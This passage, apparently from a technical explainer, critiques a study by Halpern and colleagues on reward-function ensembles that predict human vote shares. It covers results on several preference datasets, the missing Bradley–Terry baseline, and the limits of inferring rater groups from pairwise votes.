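| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

On MultiPref, a forecast that ignores the responses would easily beat the best single function. The result on the Reddit summaries is stronger evidence that the ensemble learned something about the raters. PersonalLLM's votes came from ten reward models rather than people. Halpern and colleagues do not compare the ensembles with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which can output a probability such as 0.7 without an ensemble. Their experiments therefore do not show that an ensemble predicts vote shares better than a single model with a good calibration map.

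The researchers had each function rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and the rankings were clearly distinct, though least so for the Reddit summaries. But the functions need not correspond to real groups of raters. Suppose raters split evenly between responses A and B, and also between C and D. The people who prefer A may all prefer C, or they may all prefer D, and the vote shares are the same in both cases. Vote shares on pairs also do not determine how many raters would rank a response best among several. Halpern and colleagues note that estimating that number would require data on larger sets of responses.

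An ensemble could have an advantage when the rater pool changes, because a developer could keep the functions and refit only their weights on new votes. Unlike a calibration map, new weights can raise the predicted share on one pair and lower it on another, even if both pairs had the same prediction before. Refitting would work only if the functions capture what the new raters disagree about. Halpern and colleagues did not test this approach.
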